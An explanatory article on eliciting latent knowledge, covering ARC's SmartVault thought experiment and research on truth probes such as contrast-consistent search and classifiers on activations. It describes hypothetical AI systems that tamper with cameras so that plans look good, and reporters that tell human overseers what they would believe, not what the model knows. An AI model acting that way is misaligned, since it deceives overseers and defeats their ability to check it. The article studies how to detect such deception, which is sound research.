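# Truth Probes in Language Models Presented as Eliciting Latent Knowledge

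## The 2021 problem and what a truth probe is

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's AI safety research organisation, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They wanted a training method that would keep working however capable the model became and however it reasoned internally.

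A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups built truth probes and described them, then or in follow-up work, as a way of eliciting latent knowledge. That name comes from the 2021 problem, but building a truth probe is a different and much smaller task.

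### A diamond, a camera and a predictor

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video that model rates highly.

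The ratings depend only on the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a good fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can produce the same footage as a plan that stops the thief, and so get the same rating. More cameras would help, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats installing them as sensible. It does not rely on them, because a capable enough system may find plans that defeat every sensor, and because it seems dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

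Their alternative starts from the predictor, which must represent the hacking somewhere in its computation to forecast correctly what a hacked camera will show. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering even though nothing in the video reveals it, and this is the latent knowledge of the title. Christiano and colleagues list signs of such knowledge rather than defining it formally: the question concerns something concrete in the world, the fact matters to how well the model predicts, and some feature of the computation tracks that fact and accounts for the good predictions. They set aside borderline questions, such as whether an object assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry, and focus on clear ones, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

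To get at this knowledge, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and should answer questions in ordinary language from the predictor's internal state. With an honest reporter, the people rating the plans could reject any plan for which the answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no, without having to understand how the theft worked.

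### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use people's answers to questions about scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. A weak AI could operate the vault in these scenes, since any tampering it attempted would be clumsy and visible. The hope is that the reporter would then answer honestly about complicated scenes too. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred the situation and describing it looks like the natural way to answer.

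Eliciting Latent Knowledge then describes two reporters that would do equally well in this training. Suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and people reason with a different Bayes net. The first reporter, the direct translator, maps the predictor's variables onto the human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether people would class that point as inside the SmartVault, in a robber's pack or out of the country.

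The second reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It computes what a human viewer would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

On the training scenes the viewer is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and incur the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If the people labelling the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. The two reporters come apart only when a plan fools the viewer, as in a comparison from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* of March 2022, where the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

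| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

If training produces the human simulator, the system still has an incentive to find plans that look good on camera.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues work through such cases as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker responds with a test case, a concrete way the world and the predictor might be. The builder states which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. The breaker needs a new story if that argument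 succeeds. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

Under the worst-case standard, a strategy fails as soon as the breaker can describe one plausible story in which it gives wrong answers, regardless of how likely the story is. The breaker can therefore assume a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that no real model will reason so tidily, but argues that such a predictor is neither impossible nor incoherent, and that there is no apparent reason why a method that works on messy real models should fail on a tidy one.

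The breaker must also meet three conditions: the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" excludes far-fetched stories, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it answers "banana", because ordinary training techniques should rule these out.

They give two reasons for such a strict standard. First, methods that work on models of roughly human ability might stop working soon after models pass that level, with little warning and little time to find replacements. Second, a researcher working on paper can propose and rule out many strategies in the time it takes to run one experiment.

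In one round of the game, the builder, who has already lost with training on easy scenes, proposes that a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool human observers. The operator supplies the labels because he knows what he did. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the scene as a theft. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so the training data now distinguish between them.

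The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which still reasons only with human concepts but does so more thoroughly than any observer and checks for all hundred weaknesses. It detects weakness number 9 and matches the operator's label. It errs only where the predictor itself has missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator errs there too, so the data can no longer be used to tell the good reporter from the bad one. Later the SmartVault finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors unknown to any human, and that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent. The simulator will not find this attack by reasoning in human concepts, however thoroughly, so it answers that the diamond is safe and the strategy fails.

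In the next round the builder brings in AI assistants to extend what the operator understands. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error, may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling human science. Assistants good enough to explain everything the SmartVault has learned might then need much more computation than the SmartVault itself. After several such rounds, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes that better training data will not be enough on its own, and that training must also favour one kind of reporter over another based on how it works internally. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to join the game in early 2022, likewise said that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box". The center received 197 proposals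 and paid out $274,000, with 32 prizes for strategies that survived every counterexample listed up to then. It also described a new counterexample to each of the main families of prize-winning ideas.

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Activations and linear probes

Looking inside a language model means looking at its activations, the vectors (lists of numbers) it computes as it processes text. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for every token. A model with seven billion weights typically has about 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a statement of ten tokens produces about 320 vectors.

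These numbers mean nothing to the eye. A researcher who wants to know whether they carry a certain piece of information can train a probe. She freezes the model, so that its own weights no longer change, runs it on many texts and records the vector at one layer and one token, often the last token of a statement. She then trains a small classifier to predict the property she cares about from that vector alone. For truth the usual choice is a linear probe:

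p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the statement is true. For example, if the vectors have three numbers instead of 4,096, with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 1, 2) and b = −1, then w·x is 2, adding b gives 1, and p(x) is about 0.73.

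The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a statement's activations lie. The number b sets the threshold between "false" and "true". If true and false statements separate along w, then w is a truth direction.

Researchers find w and b in one of two ways. Supervised training uses statements labeled y = 1 if true and y = 0 if false. Its most common form, logistic regression, minimizes the average of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))]. This loss penalizes confident errors more heavily, so giving a false statement a probability of 0.99 produces a loss of about 4.6, while giving it 0.6 produces a loss of about 0.9. Unsupervised training uses no labels and relies on a property that truth should have. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Unsupervised training is appealing for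 ELK because people cannot supply labels for questions they cannot answer.

A good score on the training statements proves very little, because a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 statements, even a random one. Researchers therefore test on statements that they kept out of training. Testing on statements from the same collection measures accuracy inside the training distribution. Testing on a different kind of statement involves a distribution shift, such as when a probe trained on sentences about cities is tested on sums or medical claims.

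The two results can differ widely, because other properties may correlate with truth in any one collection. Suppose the true sentences about cities mostly pair names that often occur together, like "Paris" and "France", and the false ones do not. A probe that detected only how familiar the pairing is would do very well on more sentences like these. It would also label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, because the pairing is familiar. The SmartVault's reporter has a severe form of this problem, since it learns from scenes that people understand and must answer questions about scenes they do not. The human simulator is perfect on the first kind of scene but wrong on the second whenever the viewer is fooled.

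Besides accuracy, many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the five statements correctly, an accuracy of 60 per cent.

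Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but all five statements then fall below the cut-off and accuracy drops to 40 per cent. A high AUROC thus means that the probe ranks statements well, but a cut-off chosen on one collection may not work on the next. Anyone using a probe on questions without known answers has to choose the cut-off beforehand.

### A probe as a reporter with one question

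In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues compare ELK with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. They write that in a very simple case, a researcher might discover one neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room, and could read that neuron instead of training the model to answer. A linear probe extends this from one neuron to a weighted sum of all the numbers in a vector. It resembles a very simple reporter that is attached to the model's internal state and can only answer whether a statement is true.

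A probe also avoids relying on what the model says, because it reads the model's activations instead. EleutherAI, a research group that took up the problem, says on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most common way to find out what a model knows is some variation on asking it. The group's 2023 paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, defines ELK as a search for patterns in activations that robustly track the true state of the world, especially where people cannot trust the output. This definition differs from ARC's request, which was for a way to train a model to answer questions.

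The probe's simplicity also seems to count in its favour, an argument that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" had already considered in 2021. One of its builder's strategies penalises complicated reporters, and in its strongest form trains a separate reporter for a single precise question. Even to answer one question, a human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a few concepts, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. A linear probe, with its 4,097 adjustable numbers, is about as simple as a reporter can get.

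The breaker replies that the size of the human simulator depends only on the human, while the translator grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator asked how many people are in the room has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people. With enough such layers, the translator becomes more complicated than the human simulator, and the penalty then selects the wrong reporter, even for one question. A more direct worry about the single neuron was that it might stand for "human thinks there is a diamond".

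Another of the builder's strategies resembles what some truth probes do. It runs the predictor on many inputs and penalises reporters whose answers are inconsistent with each other. If tampering is obvious in one scene and invisible in a nearly identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first can be identified as a human simulator. The breaker responds with a dishonest reporter that has learned to appear consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such reporter always exists. Otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, and people seem to need other grounds, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. They call their argument far from conclusive and leave open that some consistency check might make honesty easier than faking consistency.

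A truth probe is otherwise unlike the reporter. The reporter answers any question in ordinary language about a place that people cannot inspect, using whatever the predictor has worked out about that place, whereas a truth probe returns one number for a statement somebody has already written. The SmartVault's predictor learns from camera footage what will happen in a room, while a language model learns mostly from what people have written. The two lines of work also have different standards of success. Christiano and colleagues ask for a method that recovers the model's knowledge however the model happens to work. They describe interpretability research as more empirical, studying how present systems store knowledge in the hope of scaling the results up. An experimenter with a probe reports its accuracy or AUROC on a test set, and she must already know which statements are true to calculate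 either figure.

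## Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a truth probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in activation space along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. They expected truth to be one of the few features of a model's activations with this property.

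Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid human labels because training can reward falsehood. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained for high human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. A larger model would have the same problems, because they come from what training rewards. But truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may represent it internally even when its output is false. Burns and colleagues cite ELK as having a similar aim, though they approach the problem empirically in current models rather than in the worst case.

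### From a question to a prediction

CCS starts with a list of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts are a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. Any question with two mutually exclusive answers can be used. For example, the question could be whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, with one text ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researcher then records the activation vector at the last token of each text, usually in the last layer.

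The two vectors in a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. A probe that detected only the last word could perfectly satisfy a search for opposites by giving every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. CCS therefore normalises the two sets separately, subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector and the mean of all the "No" vectors from each "No" vector.

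Suppose one number in the vector is 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and 0 for texts ending in "No", and that the model adds 1 if the text is true. A question whose answer is yes then gives 6 for its "Yes" text and 0 for its "No" text. A question whose answer is no gives 5 and 1. With one question of each kind, the mean is 5.5 for the "Yes" texts and 0.5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's mean from its texts leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for the yes question, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the no question. This removes the effect of the last word, so the positive number now marks the true text.

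This works so well because half the answers are yes. If nine in ten were yes, the questions whose answer is yes would be left with only 0.1 and −0.1, and if every answer were yes, nothing would be left. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in each dataset, but a researcher could not do that with questions that nobody can answer.

Next comes the linear probe, which turns each normalised vector into a probability that the text is true. Call the probability p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. CCS chooses the probe's weights and threshold to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

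consistency loss = (p+ + p− − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p+ and p−)²

The consistency loss expresses negation consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The confidence loss is small only if the probe gives at least one of the two texts a probability near zero. A few cases show why CCS needs both:

| p+ | p− | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
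|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reduce the consistency loss to zero by returning 0.5 for every text, or the confidence loss to zero by returning 0 for every text. The sum of the two losses penalises both solutions. If a probe returns the same number for every text, the lowest total loss it can reach is 0.20, by returning 0.4.

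Burns and colleagues ran this optimisation ten times from random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p+ and 1 − p−. If p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes".

The confidence loss does more than stop a probe from always answering 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with a confidence loss slightly altered to treat high and low probabilities alike. On five datasets where CCS works well, average accuracy was between 81 and 100 per cent for probes trained with only the confidence loss, and between 60 and 70 per cent for those trained with only the consistency loss. Training changes meant to rule out the constant answer 0.5 did not close the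 gap.

According to Schouten and Bloem, a probe can satisfy the consistency loss trivially by using a direction along which the activations hardly vary, so that every probability is close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and the difference between the two answers often lies along one of these. Negation consistency, the idea behind the method, therefore seems to contribute less to its accuracy than the confidence loss does.

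### Which group is the true one

A probe has a loss of zero if it answers every question correctly with full confidence, or every question incorrectly with full confidence, because p+ = 0 and p− = 1 satisfy both losses as well as p+ = 1 and p− = 0 do. CCS can separate the statements into two groups, but the loss does not identify which group is true, a problem known as the sign ambiguity.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" in different groups. One must then be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. Replacing "and" with "or" gives a statement that must be true. This method requires a model that can evaluate compound statements,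 and Burns and colleagues say only that it could be done in principle.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* scored the predictions on each test set twice, once as given and once with true and false swapped, and kept the higher accuracy. A probe that got 30 per cent of the answers right therefore counted as 70 per cent accurate, and no probe could score below 50 per cent. Choosing between the two readings takes only one bit of information, but that bit came from the test labels.

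Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured how much this scoring rule helps by applying it to untrained probes with random weights. He used two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90 per cent accurate. On some of these datasets, the random probes averaged 75 per cent. Burns agreed in a reply that future work should use random probes as a baseline, since comparing a result with 50 per cent is misleading. He also pointed out that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent still cuts errors by four-fifths, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

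### Six models and ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021. GPT-J continues a text one token at a time. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the answer. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and cannot easily answer questions directly, so Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

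The ten datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, physical common sense and general yes-no questions. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each (500 from the smallest), trained on 60 per cent of them and tested on the rest. They also phrased each task in about nine ways, because small changes in wording can affect a model's answers.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compares CCS with two other methods. Zero-shot prompting asks the model the question without worked examples and takes whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. Because models often favour one answer regardless of the question, a calibrated version shifts the threshold until each answer receives half the predictions. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same activations as CCS, served as a ceiling on accuracy.

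| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five models, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by 4 percentage points, closing about a quarter of the gap to logistic regression. Without T5, the average advantage falls to less than 2 points. Calibration alone had raised the zero-shot mean from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent, a slightly larger gain than CCS then added. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot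 prompting.

A probe could reach these scores by learning something specific to each dataset, such as which label tends to be correct. To check for this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including datasets with different answer words. Probes trained on Amazon reviews reached 71.8 per cent on average, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Roger found that a single CCS probe trained on several datasets at once was about as accurate as separate probes for each.

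The transfer test is fairly good evidence that CCS finds something the datasets share, although two features made the test easier. Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each dataset, so the probe used means computed from the new questions. For each test set, they also labelled the two groups "true" and "false" in whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so a direction that stood for "true" in one dataset and "false" in another would still have scored well on both. Other researchers later found that CCS could fail when comparing plain statements with their negated forms, which none of the ten datasets was built to test.

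### Finding the direction without the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, contrastive representation clustering. For each pair, they subtracted the normalised "No" vector from the normalised "Yes" vector, then sorted the differences into two groups. If the two texts differ mainly in truth, questions whose answer is yes should end up in one group and questions whose answer is no in the other.

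One version uses the top principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, and splits them at zero. It averaged 69.2 per cent in the main comparison and 70.1 per cent in another in an appendix. A second version, which averaged 69.8 per cent, finds a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters by minimising the variance within the clusters relative to the total variance. CCS, with its two specially designed losses, did only 1 to 2 points better than either.

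The similar scores have a mathematical explanation. If a and b are the positions of the "Yes" and "No" vectors along some direction, then

variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

The left side is large when a and b each vary widely, which resembles confidence, and when one tends to rise as the other falls, which resembles consistency. This decomposition, which Schouten and Bloem take from Belrose and colleagues, gives a reason to expect the top principal component to resemble the CCS direction. Most of CCS's success seems to come from the contrast pairs, since even a standard statistical method can find a useful direction in their differences.

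The top principal component is less reliable when the truth direction does not have the most variation. Schouten and Bloem tested Llama-2-7b at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer. On sentences about which country a city is in, the top component was 51 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, while the second component was 97 per cent accurate and CCS reached 99 per cent. The top component also failed on Amazon reviews and on sentences comparing numbers, where CCS stayed above 90 per cent.

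Burns and colleagues took the success of such simple methods to mean that truth is a salient feature of the activations. They also found that CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, although results varied widely between datasets.

Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained one probe, then another whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 such probes, and the drop was especially small for UnifiedQA. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs. Burns had hoped that truth would be one of only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would identify it.

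Burns replied that the 20 probes might all be dividing the statements the same way. If every true statement lay at (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1), three probes that each read a different coordinate would all separate them perfectly and never disagree. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the one between the mean activations of true and false statements, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to roughly 50 per cent. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. Accuracy scores can't show whether this is right, because that depends on whether the probes disagree on new questions.

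### The misleading prefix

To support the claim that CCS finds what a model knows, Burns and colleagues needed a case where the model gave a wrong answer although it could have done better. They put a series of questions with absurd answers before each prompt, giving human life expectancy in the United States as 10 years and the location of the 1992 Olympics as the moon. A model that imitates its context might then answer the real question wrongly too.

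The prefix had little effect on five of the six models. But UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while its CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. If the prefix made UnifiedQA give answers that it internally represented as false, CCS recovered the model's knowledge despite those answers.

Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the models behaved in much the same way when the answers in the prefix were correct, which weakens this interpretation. The prefix may have lowered accuracy because it made the input unlike the model's usual inputs, and not because its answers were false. They also found that, after film reviews without the prefix, UnifiedQA assigned the highest probability to the tokens "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, the most likely tokens were irrelevant to the question, and many were numbers, like several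 of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues see this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. It fits equally well with a model that can no longer identify the task, which is different from one that knows the answer and outputs something else.

The result also depends on where the probe is in the model. The 83.8 per cent came from UnifiedQA's encoder. When Burns and colleagues used the decoder, which is closer to the output, the prefix reduced CCS accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, almost as large a drop as for the model's own answers. They conclude that earlier layers are less tied to the output and that CCS can make use of this. They had chosen the encoder because it generally gave a lower CCS loss, which can be measured without labels. Still, the two probes give different answers more often under the prefix, and someone who did not know the correct answers would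 have to decide which probe to trust.

Another test gives clearer evidence that CCS does more than copy the output. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and placed "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before an Amazon review, so the output at the last token should contain little information about the review's sentiment. Predictions from that output were only 71.6 per cent accurate, while CCS reached 93.7 per cent using the activations at the same token. The activations therefore contained information that the output did not express well. But nothing in the test would lead the model to hide it, and judging whether a review is favourable is much easier than judging whether a claim about the world is true.

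### What CCS recovers

Burns and colleagues describe their results as an initial step towards discovering "what language models know, distinct from what they say". They call the work a proof of concept that labels may be unnecessary for finding a model's representation of truth. In 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, presented an unsupervised algorithm for drawing out a pretrained model's skills. The algorithm was competitive with training on human labels for maths, common misconceptions and judgements of helpfulness.

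Burns and colleagues evaluated CCS by comparing the probe's answers with the correct ones, since nobody has an independent record of what a model knows. The experiments therefore didn't directly test whether the probe recovers the model's knowledge. If the model believes something false, a probe that reads that belief perfectly is marked wrong. On questions that people can answer easily, a probe that works like the human simulator scores as well as one that works like the direct translator.

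Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie or deceive, because they knew of no suitable test. They say CCS can work only if the activations contain a direction that separates true from false inputs well. This requires the model to be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and to do so while processing it. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold. A model that only needs to predict the next word may not need to evaluate whether the sentence it has just processed is true.

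Roger found signs of this problem in GPT-J. When he added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate in the last layer, but logistic regression did not. Eight layers earlier, the added text affected CCS less. He suggests that a model like GPT-J builds up abstract information in its middle layers and then discards whatever it does not need to predict the next token. This is a guess, and he could not explain why logistic regression still worked in the last layer.

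Roger also found that CCS probes were often inconsistent on questions outside their training set. Their loss was sometimes higher than the 0.20 that a probe would get by always returning 0.4. A probe might give the "Yes" text 0.95 and the "No" text 0.90, treating both a statement and its negation as almost certainly true. The averaged prediction is then (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525, which still counts as correct if the answer is yes. Accuracy can therefore stay high even when the probe's outputs do not behave like probabilities of truth. Burns replied that he sees CCS as a way of sorting statements into two groups and cares more about accuracy than loss. He added that researchers can include the hard questions themselves in the training data because the method needs no labels.

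CCS also assumes that few features besides truth are consistent across negations. Schouten and Bloem found a counterexample in COPA, one of the original ten datasets, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. With Llama-2-7b, CCS did only slightly better than chance on it. They developed a variant of CCS that ranks directions by how strongly they contrast within pairs. In the examples with the most extreme scores, the top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, such as guests going hungry and guests being gracious after a host serves dinner. The second direction picked the right answer 70 per cent of the time, so the model did represent the answer, but sentiment contrasted more strongly. The problem is general, since features unrelated to truth can provably satisfy the CCS loss just as well.

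### Why probes and outputs disagree

A probe that is more accurate than the model's own answers does not by itself show that the model knows more than it says. A talk on the *Cognitive Dissonance* study gives the example of a model that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and a probe that gets 75 per cent. The gap could mean that the model knows the truth but states a falsehood on the extra 5 per cent. But the same gap would appear if only the probe were right on 15 per cent of the questions and only the model's answer were right on another 10 per cent.

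Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements question by question. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three datasets, BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model and a linear probe gave to the correct answer. They trained the probes with labels, so the study tests whether a probe's accuracy is evidence of hidden knowledge, but doesn't test CCS itself.

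Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement between a model's direct answers and a probe's. In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe's confidence is low. In "deception", the model gives the wrong answer and the probe gives the right one, both with high confidence. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some groups of questions and the model's direct answers do better on others. Only "deception" looks like a model that knows the truth and says something else.

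The probe and the model disagreed mostly when at least one of them was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, they rarely contradicted each other with confidence, and the model was right where the probe was wrong almost as often as the reverse. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities was more accurate than either alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-J on SciQ, the model's direct answers scored 84.1 per cent, the probe 88.6 and the average 90.5. If the probe had recovered all of the model's latent knowledge, adding the model's answers should not have helped.

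CREAK was the exception, with a significant number of "deception" cases, but it also produced many cases in which the probe was wrong. It also had the largest gap in accuracy, with GPT-J's direct answers right 50.4 per cent of the time and the probe's 71.0 per cent. Direct answers at chance level suggest a badly chosen prompt as much as concealed knowledge, and Liu and colleagues, who used one prompt format per experiment, think a better one would probably change the pattern. They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, giving it training on the task comparable to the probe's. Its direct answers then beat the probe on the original model by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 on SciQ, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

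## Classifiers trained on internal states, and the negation test

Four months after contrast-consistent search appeared, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, took the more direct approach of training a classifier on labelled statements. They reasoned that an internal record of whether the last sentence was true would help a model predict the text that follows. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a good prediction is that the text will correct the mistake. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the text is more likely to turn to the other planets. If a model keeps such a record, a classifier might be able to find it in the activations.

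Azaria and Mitchell also explain why such a model would still write falsehoods. It produces one token at a time and cannot take a token back, so on their account it can write something false without concealing anything. Pluto was once the smallest planet, so "smallest" is a likely word after "Pluto is the", but few true sentences begin with "Pluto is the smallest". When they gave GPT-4 that opening, it called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, although Pluto is the second largest.

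### Six topics, one held out

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. For five topics, they filled in templates from tables of facts. True statements paired a name with a value from its own row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and false ones used a value from another row, such as 34 for hydrogen. For the sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote well-known scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 that at least one checker questioned.

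Their classifier is a small neural network that passes the 4,096 activations at a statement's last token through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to a single output between 0 and 1. It has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations already separate true from false statements along one direction. A network with three hidden layers can create some of that separation itself, so its success is weaker evidence of how the model represents truth.

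They tested two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, and trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the results for each model's best layer, averaged over three training runs.

| Topic | Statements | Example | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 (%) | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba (true) | 81.3 | 92.2 |
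| Inventions | 876 | Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language (true) | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | Indium is in the Lanthanide group (false) | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Animals | 1,008 | The llama has a diet of herbivore (true) | 60.6 | 77.7 |
| Companies | 1,200 | Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States (true) | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | Ice sinks in water due to its higher density (false) | 68.2 | 82.5 |
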